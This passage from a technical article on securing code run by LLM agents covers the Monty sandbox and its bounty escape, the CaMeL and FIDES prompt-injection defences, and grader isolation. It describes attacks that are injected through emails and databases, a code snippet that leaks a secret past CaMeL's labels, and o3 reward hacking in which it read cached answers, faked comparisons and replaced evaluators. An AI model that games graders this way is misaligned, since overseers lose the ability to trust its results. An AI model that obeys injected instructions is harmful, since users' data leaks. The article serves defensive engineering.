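The comparison with CodeShield has a different weakness. CodeShield applies general rules to any code, whereas STELP used a permission list made for this dataset. According to the paper's table, CodeShield covers only two of the 12 kinds of flaw in the test. Its 68% result shows that a general scanner is a poor substitute for an allowlist, but not that STELP's interpreter enforces an allowlist better than other methods would.

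In a separate test of whether STELP runs permitted code correctly, its output matched the expected output on all 361 programs from another dataset. These programs were selected for compatibility with the configuration, so the result is evidence that STELP behaves like Python within the subset it supports, but not that the subset is large enough.

Speed is rarely a problem. On 262 programs, the median delay compared with `exec` was 0.19 milliseconds, far less than a typical call to a tool or a model. The average was 4.93 milliseconds because a few programs were much slower. The slowest took 520 milliseconds longer than under `exec`, so it would have exceeded the safety test's 200-millisecond time limit. Loops slow down the most because the interpreter processes each node again on every pass. An agent that filters a long table row by row will therefore be delayed more than one that makes three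 tool calls.

### Monty's separate virtual machine

Pydantic, a company known for a Python data validation library, built Monty, an interpreter written in Rust that doesn't use ordinary Python objects. According to Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, it parses Python code and executes it on its own virtual machine, without using any part of the standard Python interpreter. The virtual machine executes bytecode, as Python's does, but has no instruction that opens a file or a network connection.

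A string in smolagents is a real Python string with references into the host process, whereas a string in Monty is data in Monty's memory, with references only to other parts of Monty. Monty can therefore include functions that other systems have to ban, and Pydantic's *Built-in functions* lists `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` and `type` among those it supports. Its `eval` can only run more Monty code, under the same limits as the code that called it. Pydantic had earlier published a runner based on standard Python compiled to WebAssembly. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) reports that code in that runner could reach the host's JavaScript environment and take over the server.

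Pydantic's *Security Model* describes what Monty code can access. By default, the code can read the clock and a source of random numbers, and developers can change both. It can access anything else only if the host program provides it. When the travel program calls `search_flights`, Monty pauses and sends the function's name and its three arguments to the host program, which runs the real function and returns the list of flights. The code never receives the function itself, so it can't follow a link from the function to the host program's module, as it could under `exec`.

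To share a more complicated object from the host program, such as a customer's account, the developer wraps it and lists the attributes and methods that the code may use. Both lists start empty. If a permitted method returns another object, the call fails unless the developer has written a policy for that object too. This stops code from using a permitted object to reach an unexpected one, which both smolagents escapes relied on.

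The host program can also save a paused program and continue it later. In the travel example, the host could pause the program at `book_flight`, save its state in a few kilobytes, and resume it the next morning when the user approves the flight. The host has to store that state where an attacker can't change it, because Monty doesn't check who produced it. An altered file could contain different resource limits or request other tool calls.

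This design requires Pydantic to rebuild each Python feature, and Pydantic's *Limitations* lists the gaps. Monty supports `min` and `lambda`, but it rejects the `del` statement, generator functions and some kinds of decorator before it runs any code. It can't use third-party packages, and it lacks many standard modules, some because they would breach the sandbox and others because nobody has written them yet.

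These gaps seem to matter little on tasks that consist mainly of tool calls. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, the page for a hosted version of Monty, reports an October 2026 benchmark in which eight models did the same long tasks both with direct tool calls and with code. Seven of the eight solved at least 92% of the tasks with code running in Monty, and none did worse than with direct calls. Pydantic chose the applications. It recommends a container for agents that must install packages or run build tools.

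Monty also starts quickly. In tests for Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives*, a new session took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 195 for a Docker container and 0.1 for plain `exec`. The comparison favors Monty somewhat, because its worker process was already running while the container started from scratch. Starting the first worker takes about 5 milliseconds.

Monty can cap memory, execution time and the number of requests to the host program. The virtual machine enforces the memory cap itself, so a program that tries to build a string of a trillion characters gets an error before Monty allocates memory for it. In *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had a coding agent test an earlier release, and the limits on time, memory and recursion worked as advertised. The time and memory limits are off unless the developer sets them. After a program hits either limit, the host program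 should discard the session, because Monty's memory may be in an inconsistent state.

### The attempts to break Monty

In April 2026 Pydantic put Monty on a public server and offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret stored there. In *Hack Monty 2*, Colvin (2026) counted about 1.5 million requests from some 650 IP addresses. Owen Kwan of Veria Labs got the secret in less than 48 hours.

The flaw was in how Monty managed its memory. Rust's compiler prevents most memory errors, except in code marked `unsafe`, where programmers must guarantee correctness themselves. *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026) explains that Monty's `unsafe` code relied on the garbage collector, which frees memory no longer in use, never to free an object that was still needed. But the collector didn't count a list as in use while Monty was sorting it. An attacker could sort a list with a function that made the collector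 run partway through. The collector would then free the list, the attacker's data would take its place, and Monty would keep using that data as if it were the list.

Checking the syntax tree wouldn't have stopped this attack. Sorting with a function is a permitted operation, as normal as the `min` call in the travel program, but the interpreter carried it out wrongly. A separate virtual machine removes the links between Python objects that attackers used in smolagents, but security then also depends on the virtual machine having no exploitable bugs.

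Pydantic fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16 and reviewed the remaining `unsafe` code. A second round began on 30 May with a $10,000 prize, and according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, nobody escaped. That is better evidence than STELP's benchmark, because the attackers could study Monty's source code, see what failed and try again. But it covers only people who thought $10,000 was worth the effort, and someone who found a flaw might earn more by keeping it secret. The number of requests is a poor measure of safety, because the first round had over a million and still ended in an escape.

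The software has also changed considerably since those rounds. Pydantic (2026) released version 1.7.0 on 24 November and labels it stable. Each new feature adds code that earlier attackers never tested, so the company's continuing payments for reported vulnerabilities matter more than the result of any one round.

After the first round, Pydantic moved Monty into a separate worker process because, it says, no interpreter can be fully crash-proof against hostile input. If a program crashes the worker, the host program keeps running and starts a new worker. The worker starts with no environment variables, which often hold passwords, so an attacker who takes it over won't find them in its memory. But the worker runs on the same machine with the host program's privileges, so an attacker who escapes from Monty gains those privileges unless the operating system restricts the worker further. By default,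 a worker is replaced only after 1,000 sessions, and an attacker who controlled it could see the sessions it handled until then. Pydantic recommends a new worker for every session when users don't trust each other.

Even a flawless interpreter would not restrict the tools, which run in the host program with all of its privileges. Pydantic warns that Monty can't make an unsafe tool safe. For example, a tool that fetches any address it receives gives the generated code access to the whole network.

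## Tracking where data came from before a tool call runs

Suppose a user named Nora asks an agent to send Bob the budget, using the address in his latest email. The agent writes this program:

```python
email = get_last_email()
address = extract("Bob's email address", email, EmailAddress)
budget = read_file("budget.txt")
send_email(recipient=address, body=budget)
```

`extract` gives the email to a language model, which returns an address. But the latest email came from an attacker posing as Bob and contains the attacker's address. The program calls only permitted tools with arguments of the right type, so it passes a syntax tree check. A restricted interpreter then runs it as written, and the attacker gets the budget. To prevent this, the host program has to track where the address came from and who is allowed to read the file.

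CaMeL keeps track of both. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models, as Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

### Two models and an interpreter

The first model, called privileged, reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted subset of Python. It never reads the emails, files or web pages that the tools return. The second model, called quarantined, reads that untrusted text and returns data in a format the program specifies, but it can't call tools. If an email contains the instruction "forward every file to me", the quarantined model may be fooled into returning a wrong address, but it can't change the program.

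Willison's original design stopped there, and this attacker can still succeed by supplying a wrong address. CaMeL adds an interpreter that walks the syntax tree and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. A value computed from several others inherits all of their sources, and only people who may read every input may read it.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows why the rule for readers matters even without an attacker. Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures and another from Marco asking about them. Only Alex may read a reply based on both emails, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own.

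In simplified form, the labels and a policy for sending email might look like this:

```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Labelled:
    value: object
    sources: frozenset
    readers: frozenset

def derive(value, *inputs):
    sources = frozenset.union(*(i.sources for i in inputs))
    readers = frozenset.intersection(*(i.readers for i in inputs))
    return Labelled(value, sources, readers)

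def check_email(recipient, body):
    if recipient.sources <= {"user"}:
        return "allow"      # the address came from the user alone
    if recipient.value in body.readers:
        return "allow"      # the recipient may already read the text
    return "ask"
```

Text written directly in the program, such as `"budget.txt"`, counts as coming from the user and doesn't restrict the readers. Nora's program then produces these labels:

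| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | inbox | Nora, the attacker |
| `address` | user, inbox | Nora, the attacker |
| `budget` | user, file store | Nora, Bob |

Before calling `send_email`, the interpreter runs `check_email`. The address comes partly from the inbox, so the first test fails. The attacker isn't a permitted reader of the budget, so the second fails too, and the host program prompts Nora. If the email had really come from Bob, the agent would have sent the file without prompting her, because Bob is already allowed to read it.

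The split also lets the system work without sending Nora's emails to the company that runs the privileged model. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on her own computer.

### What a fixed plan gives up

CaMeL is a plan-then-execute design, meaning the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, contrast such designs with the usual loop, where the model chooses each step after reading the last result. As with the travel program, injected text can't add a step to a fixed plan but can still corrupt the data the plan uses. If the plan is to summarize a web page and email the summary to the chief executive, whoever controls the page can put a phishing message in that email. The policy above would allow this because it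 doesn't check where the email's body came from.

This design makes agents less flexible. In about 20 of the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the tools return, according to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). A program with an if-statement can handle some of these tasks, such as creating a calendar entry if an email asks for a meeting. Untrusted text can then influence which branch runs, though it can't add a new one, and that influence can be enough for an attack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a screen and reports that a fake cookie banner got past its defenses.

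Other tasks, such as "do whatever is on today's to-do list", could require almost any tool. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that when CaMeL had to read a file and follow its instructions, the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, which let the file's author choose the actions. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policy checks turned off.

The privileged model also has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so each tool's description must state exactly what the tool returns. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, added these descriptions and still found that most failures came from committing to a plan too early. In some cases, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the program that called it continued without detecting the mismatch.

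Letting the model write a new plan after an error helps, but the error message may contain an attacker's text. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, avoids this by rehearsing its program on simulated data until it works and only then running it on the real tools. Rehearsing also reduces the risk that the agent buys a second ticket after a program fails halfway.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual tool-calling loop. It replaces untrusted text with a variable name, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the text. If the model needs to know whether an email requests a meeting, a quarantined model can read the email and answer only yes or no, which limits what an injected instruction can do. The published tests didn't include this restriction on answers. The model may also read the full text, but everything it does afterwards counts as influenced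 by untrusted data, and the policies block sensitive tools.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service, and plants attackers' instructions in the data that tools return. In the revised version of the CaMeL paper, agents solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's results for two models under attack. One of 963 attacks succeeded with o4-mini and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models differed much more in how often they completed the user's task, which o4-mini did in 74% of the travel runs and Gemini in 1%.

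CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. With GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task.

Other teams have found a much larger loss of usefulness. In a test for *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. In tests for *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL completed fewer than half of the tasks, compared with 83% for an undefended agent. Both papers promote rival systems, and connecting CaMeL to a different test setup may have caused it to fail some tasks.

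The policies probably explain part of the difference. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL three times on each of 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 32 of 48 runs with the policy checks off and 18 with them on. The estimates are rough because there are so few tasks, but a second model showed a similar drop. A strict policy blocks some legitimate tasks that require the agent to act on untrusted data, such as paying a bill that arrives as a file. Developers should therefore measure the drop with their own tasks and policies rather than rely on the 77%.

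The attack results are also weaker evidence for labels than they appear. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain. The fixed plan generally blocks those attacks by itself, which leaves 47 combinations that test the labels and policies.

FIDES tests the policies more clearly because it doesn't fix the plan. With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES without policy checks and none on FIDES with them, after removing cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. However, when there was no attack, FIDES with policy checks solved 59% of the office tasks, compared with 75% for the ordinary agent, and 53% of the banking tasks, compared with 99%.

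Newer models resist these particular attacks much better. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents, and GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defense. They warn against reading this as immunity, because attackers who adapted their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. CaMeL also seems to reduce task success less for stronger models. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL without policies lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

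### Where labels get lost

Labels protect data only while they stay attached to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents: one coordinated the work, one read a database, and one sent messages. The user wanted to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but an attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the hidden instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

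The repair gives requests between agents a separate field for data. The interpreter rejects any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output, and the labels stay attached to the data. In the adapted benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the repair.

A program can also reveal a secret without copying it. CaMeL blocks an email that the program sends only if a private balance is above 10,000, because sending it would reveal the balance's size. Garby and colleagues found that a longer program gets around this. Here is a version of it:

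```python
small = True
large = True
if balance > 10000:
    small = False
if small:
    large = False
if large:
    send_email("eve@example.com", "The balance is over 10,000")
```

If the balance is above 10,000, `small` becomes false and gets a private label. Python then skips `large = False`, so `large` stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when an assignment runs, but here the skipped assignment reveals that the balance is above 10,000. An interpreter could prevent this leak by using the syntax tree to label every variable that either branch of an if-statement might change.

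An outside attacker can't easily exploit this gap, because the privileged model writes the program before reading any untrusted text. The gap matters more if the model itself is the adversary. Garby and colleagues also found a simpler bug that ordinary programs can trigger: untrusted values counted as trusted once they were inserted into a string. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes other leaks through timing, error messages and loops. For example, a program that requests a web page once for each unit of a secret number reveals the number to anyone who can read the server's logs.

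Two successors try to rule out such mistakes more systematically. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and wrote a computer-checked proof that its interpreter tracks labels correctly. Odersky and colleagues have the agent write Scala, a language whose compiler can check what a function has access to. Their system, TACIT, keeps secrets in a wrapper, and the program can process them only with functions that have no side effects. The compiler rejects any other use of the secrets before the program runs. In 131 trials with the model MiniMax M2.5, secrets leaked in 11 trials without the wrapper and in none with it. TACIT doesn't cover leaks through timing.

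### Policies, approvals and mistaken requests

Someone has to write and maintain the policies. In CaMeL, each tool has its own policy function in Python. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules, and recommend a dedicated policy language with shared modules.

Labelling also takes work. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, which Microsoft added to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, the framework treats them as trusted and public, which silently removes the protection. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted. That would be safer, for the same reason that an allowlist is safer than a denylist, but it would block more harmless calls until developers had labelled their tools.

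When a policy doesn't determine whether to allow a call, the host program usually asks the user, and people who get too many questions start to approve them without reading. Tallam and Miller suggest asking nothing for harmless reads, requiring a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and keeping the strictest approval for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. This division is sensible, but they didn't test it on CaMeL. Labels can at least make the questions more informative. In Nora's case, the host program can show that the address came from an email and belongs to someone who doesn't have access to the budget.

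CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the privileged model follows it. If Nora names the wrong file or pastes an attacker's text into her request, the labels still look fine and the agent carries out the mistake. The same happens if the privileged model invents an address, because CaMeL labels text in the program as coming from the user. A host program can catch some of these cases by checking that the address appears in the user's message or contact list.

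Randori lets the privileged model mark certain uses of untrusted data as acceptable when it writes the program. With one model, this raised the number of banking runs solved from 30 to 36 out of 48. Across three models, the attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs with this feature. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking every payment based on a file would have stopped the attack, but also payment of the real bill, because the labels show that the payment details came from the file but not whether the bill is genuine.

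## Protecting the host program's own variables and modules

CaMeL's policies apply when a program calls a tool, but generated code can also change the host program's memory without calling one. Host programs often give the code direct access to their own data, so the code can do this without breaking any restriction.

Python doesn't copy a value when a program assigns it to a variable. As Real Python's *python assignment operator* explains, the variable holds a reference to an object in memory. If the host program puts its list of flights in the generated code's namespace, the host program and the generated code share the same list, so a change made by either one affects the other.

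Suppose the host program has shown a user two flights in order of departure and still holds the list:

```python
flights = [
    {"id": "SK907", "price": 180,
     "bag": {"fee": 45, "included": False}},
    {"id": "TP481", "price": 210,
     "bag": {"fee": 0, "included": True}},
]
```

The user asks which flight is cheaper with a checked bag, and the model writes:

```python
for flight in flights:
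    flight["price"] += flight["bag"]["fee"]
    flight["bag"]["included"] = True
flights.sort(key=lambda flight: flight["price"])
flights = flights[:1]
print(flights[0]["id"])
```

The program prints TP481, which is correct. But if the host program passed in its original list, the host's records are now wrong. SK907 costs 225 and seems to include a bag nobody has paid for, and TP481 has moved to the top. If the user asks for "the first one", meaning the first on the screen, the host program will book TP481 instead.

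The host program could have passed the list in any of these forms:

```python
original = flights
shallow = list(flights)           # a new list of the same records
deep = copy.deepcopy(flights)     # a new list of new records
text = json.dumps(flights)        # text that the other side parses
```

The table shows which of the program's edits would reach the host program's list in each case:

| Edit | Original | Shallow copy | Deep copy | JSON text |
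|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the fee to `price` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Set `included` to `True` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sort the list | Yes | No | No | No |
| Assign a new list to `flights` | No | No | No | No |

A shallow copy can appear to work when a developer tests it by sorting the list. Copying each record as well, with `[dict(f) for f in flights]`, protects the prices but not the bag details, which are one level deeper.

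The last edit does not affect the host program because it only makes the name `flights` refer to a different list within the code's own namespace. The host program loses this protection if it calls `exec(code)` at the top level of a module without supplying a namespace. The code then runs in the module's own namespace and can replace any of its variables.

### Costs and limits of copying

A deep copy takes time and memory in proportion to the size of the data. That hardly matters for fifty flights, but it is better to pass only the part the code needs when a table has millions of rows. `deepcopy` also fails on objects such as locks, open files and most database connections. It returns functions unchanged, so the host program and the generated code still share any function stored in a record.

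JSON can carry only plain data. It turns tuples into lists and numeric dictionary keys into strings, and dates must first be converted to text. Python's `pickle` format handles far more types, but reading a pickle can run code hidden in it. Hugging Face therefore made JSON the default format for moving data to and from smolagents' remote executors, and smolagents raises an error for anything JSON can't safely represent. Developers can turn on pickle as a fallback, but the documentation advises this only if they fully trust the execution environment. People usually choose a remote executor because they don't trust the code, so few should use this option.

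The results of generated code need as much care as its inputs. If the code can define its own classes, copying or converting one of its objects may run methods defined in that code. A separate process should therefore convert the results to text, so that the host program only has to parse the text and check the values.

Tools can also return shared objects. Suppose `search_flights` caches its results and returns the cached list itself. The program above would then edit the cache. The next search would return 225 as the airline's price for SK907, and running the program again would add the bag fee a second time. The tool should return a new copy on each call.

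### Modules and built-in names

Python normally loads a module once per process, so generated code that imports a module gets the same object as the host program. These two lines look harmless:

```python
import decimal
decimal.getcontext().prec = 4
```

A model might write `decimal.getcontext().prec = 4` to get tidier output from `decimal`, a Python module for exact decimal arithmetic that is useful for money. The setting applies to the whole thread, so if the host program runs the code in its own thread, its later `decimal` calculations are also rounded to four significant digits. Adding a fee of 10.00 to a fare of 1,234.56 then gives 1,245. A call to `random.seed` in the same process also makes the host program's later choices from the `random` module predictable.

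Code can also replace a module's functions. If it assigns to `json.dumps`, every part of the host program that calls the function through the module gets the replacement. *Assignment to Ellipsis and NotImplemented*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, lists other things that code can harmfully overwrite, including `int`, the cached copy of a module, and the function behind import statements. If each generated program has its own small table of built-in functions, changes made through that table affect only that program instead of accumulating in a shared one.

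The travel agent's tree checker rejects assignments to attributes, and it rejects `flights.sort` because `sort` isn't on its allowlist. But it accepts `flight["price"] = 0`. That assignment looks the same in the syntax tree whether the generated code or the host program created the record, so a tree check can't replace copying the host's records.

### Keeping variables between steps

Agents usually write several programs per task, and the host program has to decide whether to keep variables from one to the next. Ma and colleagues keep them by using a persistent interpreter in their benchmark, and smolagents' local executor also keeps its state between runs. According to the software developer Imankulov, smolagents' remote executors keep variables too, by sending code to a Jupyter kernel, the process that runs code in interactive notebooks.

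A persistent session is convenient because a thousand search results can stay in memory without passing through the model. But mistakes also persist. If a program stores the lowest price under the name `min`, a later call to `min` fails with an error. A stand-in for a tool is worse, because it fails silently:

```python
def book_flight(flight_id, seats=1):
    return {"status": "booked", "id": flight_id}
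```

A model might define a fake function with the same name as a ticket-buying tool to test its program without buying anything. If the definition remains in the session, the next program will call the fake function instead of the real tool, and the agent will tell the user about a ticket that doesn't exist.

Whether an interpreter prevents this depends on how it stores and looks up names. In Hugging Face's *test python interpreter*, a set of tests for a 2024 predecessor of the smolagents interpreter, the host program passes tools and variables in separate dictionaries. Running `y = add_two(x)` adds `y` to the variables and leaves the tools unchanged. The order of lookup also matters. The 2025 smolagents code in the forum thread *I’m trying to run this piece of code that i have found* looks for a called function among the variables first, so the interpreter also has to refuse assignments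 to tool names.

CAMEL, an agent framework unrelated to the CaMeL defense, keeps tools and variables in a single table. According to CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.interpreters.internal_python_interpreter*, the variables start as a copy of the tool table, and a reset restores that copy. An assignment to `book_flight` would therefore hide the real tool until the next reset. The interpreter can also match an unknown variable name to a similar one. This is risky for an agent that spends money, because a wrong match could book the wrong flight instead of stopping the program with an error.

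The alternative is to give each program a fresh namespace. The standard Python tool in ms-enclave's *Built-in Tools* starts a new process for every call, while a separate notebook tool keeps variables between calls. Databricks' *Let agents run code* describes a service that creates a new sandbox by default but keeps variables and files if the agent passes the previous sandbox's ID.

When each step runs in a fresh namespace, the model has to carry data forward some other way. KodeAgent, an agent framework, prompts the model to print anything it will need in the next step. Printing uses tokens, and it puts any instructions hidden in the data into the model's input.

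A compromise is to use a fresh namespace but keep a small set of values that the program explicitly saves:

```python
def run_step(source, kept, tools):
    tree = ast.parse(source)
    check(tree)
    code = compile(tree, "step", "exec")
    namespace = {**tools,
                 "__builtins__": dict(BUILTINS),
                 "keep": json.loads(kept)}
    exec(code, namespace)
    return json.dumps(namespace["keep"])
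```

A program saves its search results with `keep["flights"] = flights`, and the next program reads them from `keep`. `kept` is JSON text, so the programs never share an object with each other or with the host program. `BUILTINS` is a short table of permitted functions. Each program starts with a new copy of this table and the original tools, so if one program replaces `book_flight`, the replacement doesn't carry over to the next. The tree checker also rejects any such replacement, because it allows a tool's name only in a call. A checker for a larger part of Python would also have to look for the name in function definitions, parameters, imports and exception handlers.

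Other systems have similarly narrow interfaces. In Zitnik Lab's *Python Executor Tools*, the program takes named values as input and returns its answer in a variable called `result`. Google Cloud's *Python code tools* describes a platform where the model can't change the session's stored variables directly. Only Python tools and callbacks (functions the platform runs at set points) can.

### Read-only views, snapshots and rollback

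A read-only view gives code access to data without copying it. In Python, `types.MappingProxyType(flight)` creates a view of a flight record that rejects `flight["price"] = 0`. It still allows `flight["bag"]["fee"] = 0`, because the inner dictionary is ordinary. Similarly, a tuple of flight records prevents code from reordering the records but not from editing them. Views suit large tables and protect well against mistakes, but they refer to the original data, so they are a weak defense against an attacker.

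The `Labelled` class in the email example has the same gap. It is frozen, so code can't replace its value, but if the value is a list, code can still add to it. A program could add an attacker's address to a list labelled as coming from the user without changing the label. An interpreter that tracks sources must therefore update the label on every edit or forbid in-place edits.

The host program can detect changes it failed to prevent by taking a snapshot of its data before running the code and comparing it with the data afterwards. The snapshot must be a deep copy or serialized text. A shallow copy shares its records with the original, so if the code edits a price in a record, the price changes in both and the comparison finds no difference.

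The host program should check that the expected changes occurred and reject any others. Ma and colleagues compare snapshots of the data in their simulated mobile apps before and after each task, and score how closely the changes match the expected ones. About half of the runs by GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5 Opus that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 failed a stricter review of the agent's actions. Among these high-scoring runs, 32 of GPT-5.4's and 22 of Opus's had unintended side effects. A score that gives partial credit can remain high when the agent creates an extra calendar invitation, even though the user may care a great deal about that error.

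Comparing snapshots also misses temporary changes. If generated code can edit the spending limit, it can raise the limit, buy an expensive ticket and restore the old value, and the two snapshots will be identical. The limit therefore has to be stored where the code can't change it.

Errors can leave changes half-finished. Suppose a third flight has no bag information. The program above stops with an error at that flight, after raising the price of SK907 to 225. If the model fixes the error and reruns the program on the same list, the price rises again, to 270.

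The simplest form of rollback is to let the code work on a copy and accept the result only if the code finishes. `run_step` does this. If an error occurs, it returns no new text, and the host program still has the old text. After a timeout, the host program should discard the whole session, as with Monty.

The record of tool calls must not be part of the data that the host program rolls back. Otherwise, if `book_flight` succeeds and a later line fails, the rollback erases the record of the purchase and the agent may buy the ticket again.

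### What a separate process protects

The operating system gives each process its own memory, so code in a separate process can't sort the host program's lists or replace its modules. This protects against forgotten shared references better than copying individual objects within one process. But the way developers start the process and exchange data with it can undo much of this benefit.

Python's `multiprocessing` module normally sends objects between processes as pickles. An attacker who controls the worker process could send a pickle that runs code in the host program as soon as the host reads it. Sending JSON as plain bytes avoids this. Before version 3.14, the module by default started workers on Linux as copies of the host process. Code in such a worker can't change the host program's variables, but it may find copies of the host's passwords in the worker's memory.

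Generated code can also affect the host program through files. The Python interpreter in DSPy, a framework for programs that use language models, copies changes to files in its sandbox back to the original files by default. This is useful when an agent is supposed to edit a document, but it means the sandbox isolates only memory. The operating system has to limit what the process can reach in the rest of the system.

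### Keeping a grader apart from the code it grades

Shared memory is especially risky when the host program grades the code, because changing one value can turn a failure into a pass. Benchmarks and training systems grade code, and so does an agent that saves a new tool only if it passes some tests. A simple grader might look like this:

```python
expected = reference(data)
passed = solution(data) == expected
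```

`reference` computes the correct answer, and `solution` is the model's function. The correct answer is in memory while the solution runs, so the solution can search for it. The `==` operator calls a method of whatever object the solution returned, and that method can return `True` for any comparison. The solution can also replace functions the grader uses, including the one that measures time.

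Models have used all of these weaknesses. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by the AI testing organization METR, describes several cases with OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, o3 wrote code that found the answer the scoring system had already computed and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the timer depended on, so the routine seemed almost infinitely fast. In another run, o3 changed how its result compared with other values so that every comparison succeeded. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score.

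An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of METR's tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder. The true rates could be higher for both sets, because each of METR's two methods for finding suspicious runs missed cases that the other caught.

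These cases fit the description of a model pursuing a goal its users don't want. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics routine matched the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On another task, telling the model not to cheat had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. METR considered the behavior fairly benign because o3 openly described what it was doing.

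*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, found explicit cases in both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a research institute that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, reports many cases in 2026 that looked deliberate. It cites several sources that found models using longer and more complicated exploits. The US standards agency NIST advises that scoring functions must resist subversion by the models they grade, and notes that this is particularly difficult when agents can run code.

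A safer grader runs the solution elsewhere and accepts only text from it:

```python
answer = run_separately(source, json.dumps(data), seconds=5)
passed = json.loads(answer) == reference(data)
```

Like `run_in_worker` earlier, `run_separately` stands for code that uses a new process. The grader computes the correct answer only after the solution has stopped running. `json.loads` produces plain values, so the solution can't supply its own comparison method. The grader also measures the time from outside the process. This includes startup time, so the grader should time many repetitions of very fast routines together.

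The solution must also have no write access to the scoring code, the tests or the stored answers. Otherwise, even from a separate process, it could edit a file that the grader loads later. Coding agents often need to edit tests, so the host program can let them edit a copy, grade with its own unmodified tests, and show a person the differences.

Separation doesn't stop a model from writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns memorized answers. In *EvilGenie*, tests that the model hadn't seen improved detection only slightly, even though they should catch such programs. A language model that reviewed the code was highly effective in clear cases.

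METR suggests that reviewers who find an exploit during training fix the scoring code rather than penalize the model. A fix removes the opportunity to cheat, while a penalty might teach the model to cheat in ways reviewers can't see.

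## Limiting and reversing changes that tools make outside the program

A separate process protects the host program's memory, but it doesn't protect the airline's booking records. Suppose the travel agent also has a tool that cancels bookings, and the model writes this line:

```python
cancel_booking("LX7Q2M")
```

The line passes every check on the code, but the tool runs outside the isolated process with real credentials, so the user still loses a ticket if LX7Q2M is the wrong booking. Preventing or repairing such damage depends on the tools, the services behind them, and how the host program handles each call.

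### Which changes can be undone

Most tools are read-only, reversible or irreversible. The host program can place fairly loose limits on read-only calls and should place the strictest limits on irreversible ones.

| Call | Class | What reversing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | Read-only | Nothing |
| Save a draft itinerary | Reversible | Restoring the previous version |
| Book a refundable ticket | Reversible at a cost | Canceling in time and paying any fee |
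| Email the itinerary to a client | Irreversible | Impossible once the client has it |

A call's class can depend on its arguments and timing as well as on the tool. A `book_flight` call is reversible for a refundable fare but not for the cheapest one, and even a refundable ticket loses its value after departure. The host program can use the fare rules to classify each call, or treat every call to the tool as irreversible.

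Read-only calls can also cause harm. If a program fetches a web page and includes a password in the address, the site's owner receives the password.

### Hints from the tool's server

Servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can describe each tool's effects with hints. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains these three:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
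|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes can delete or overwrite, not just add | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |

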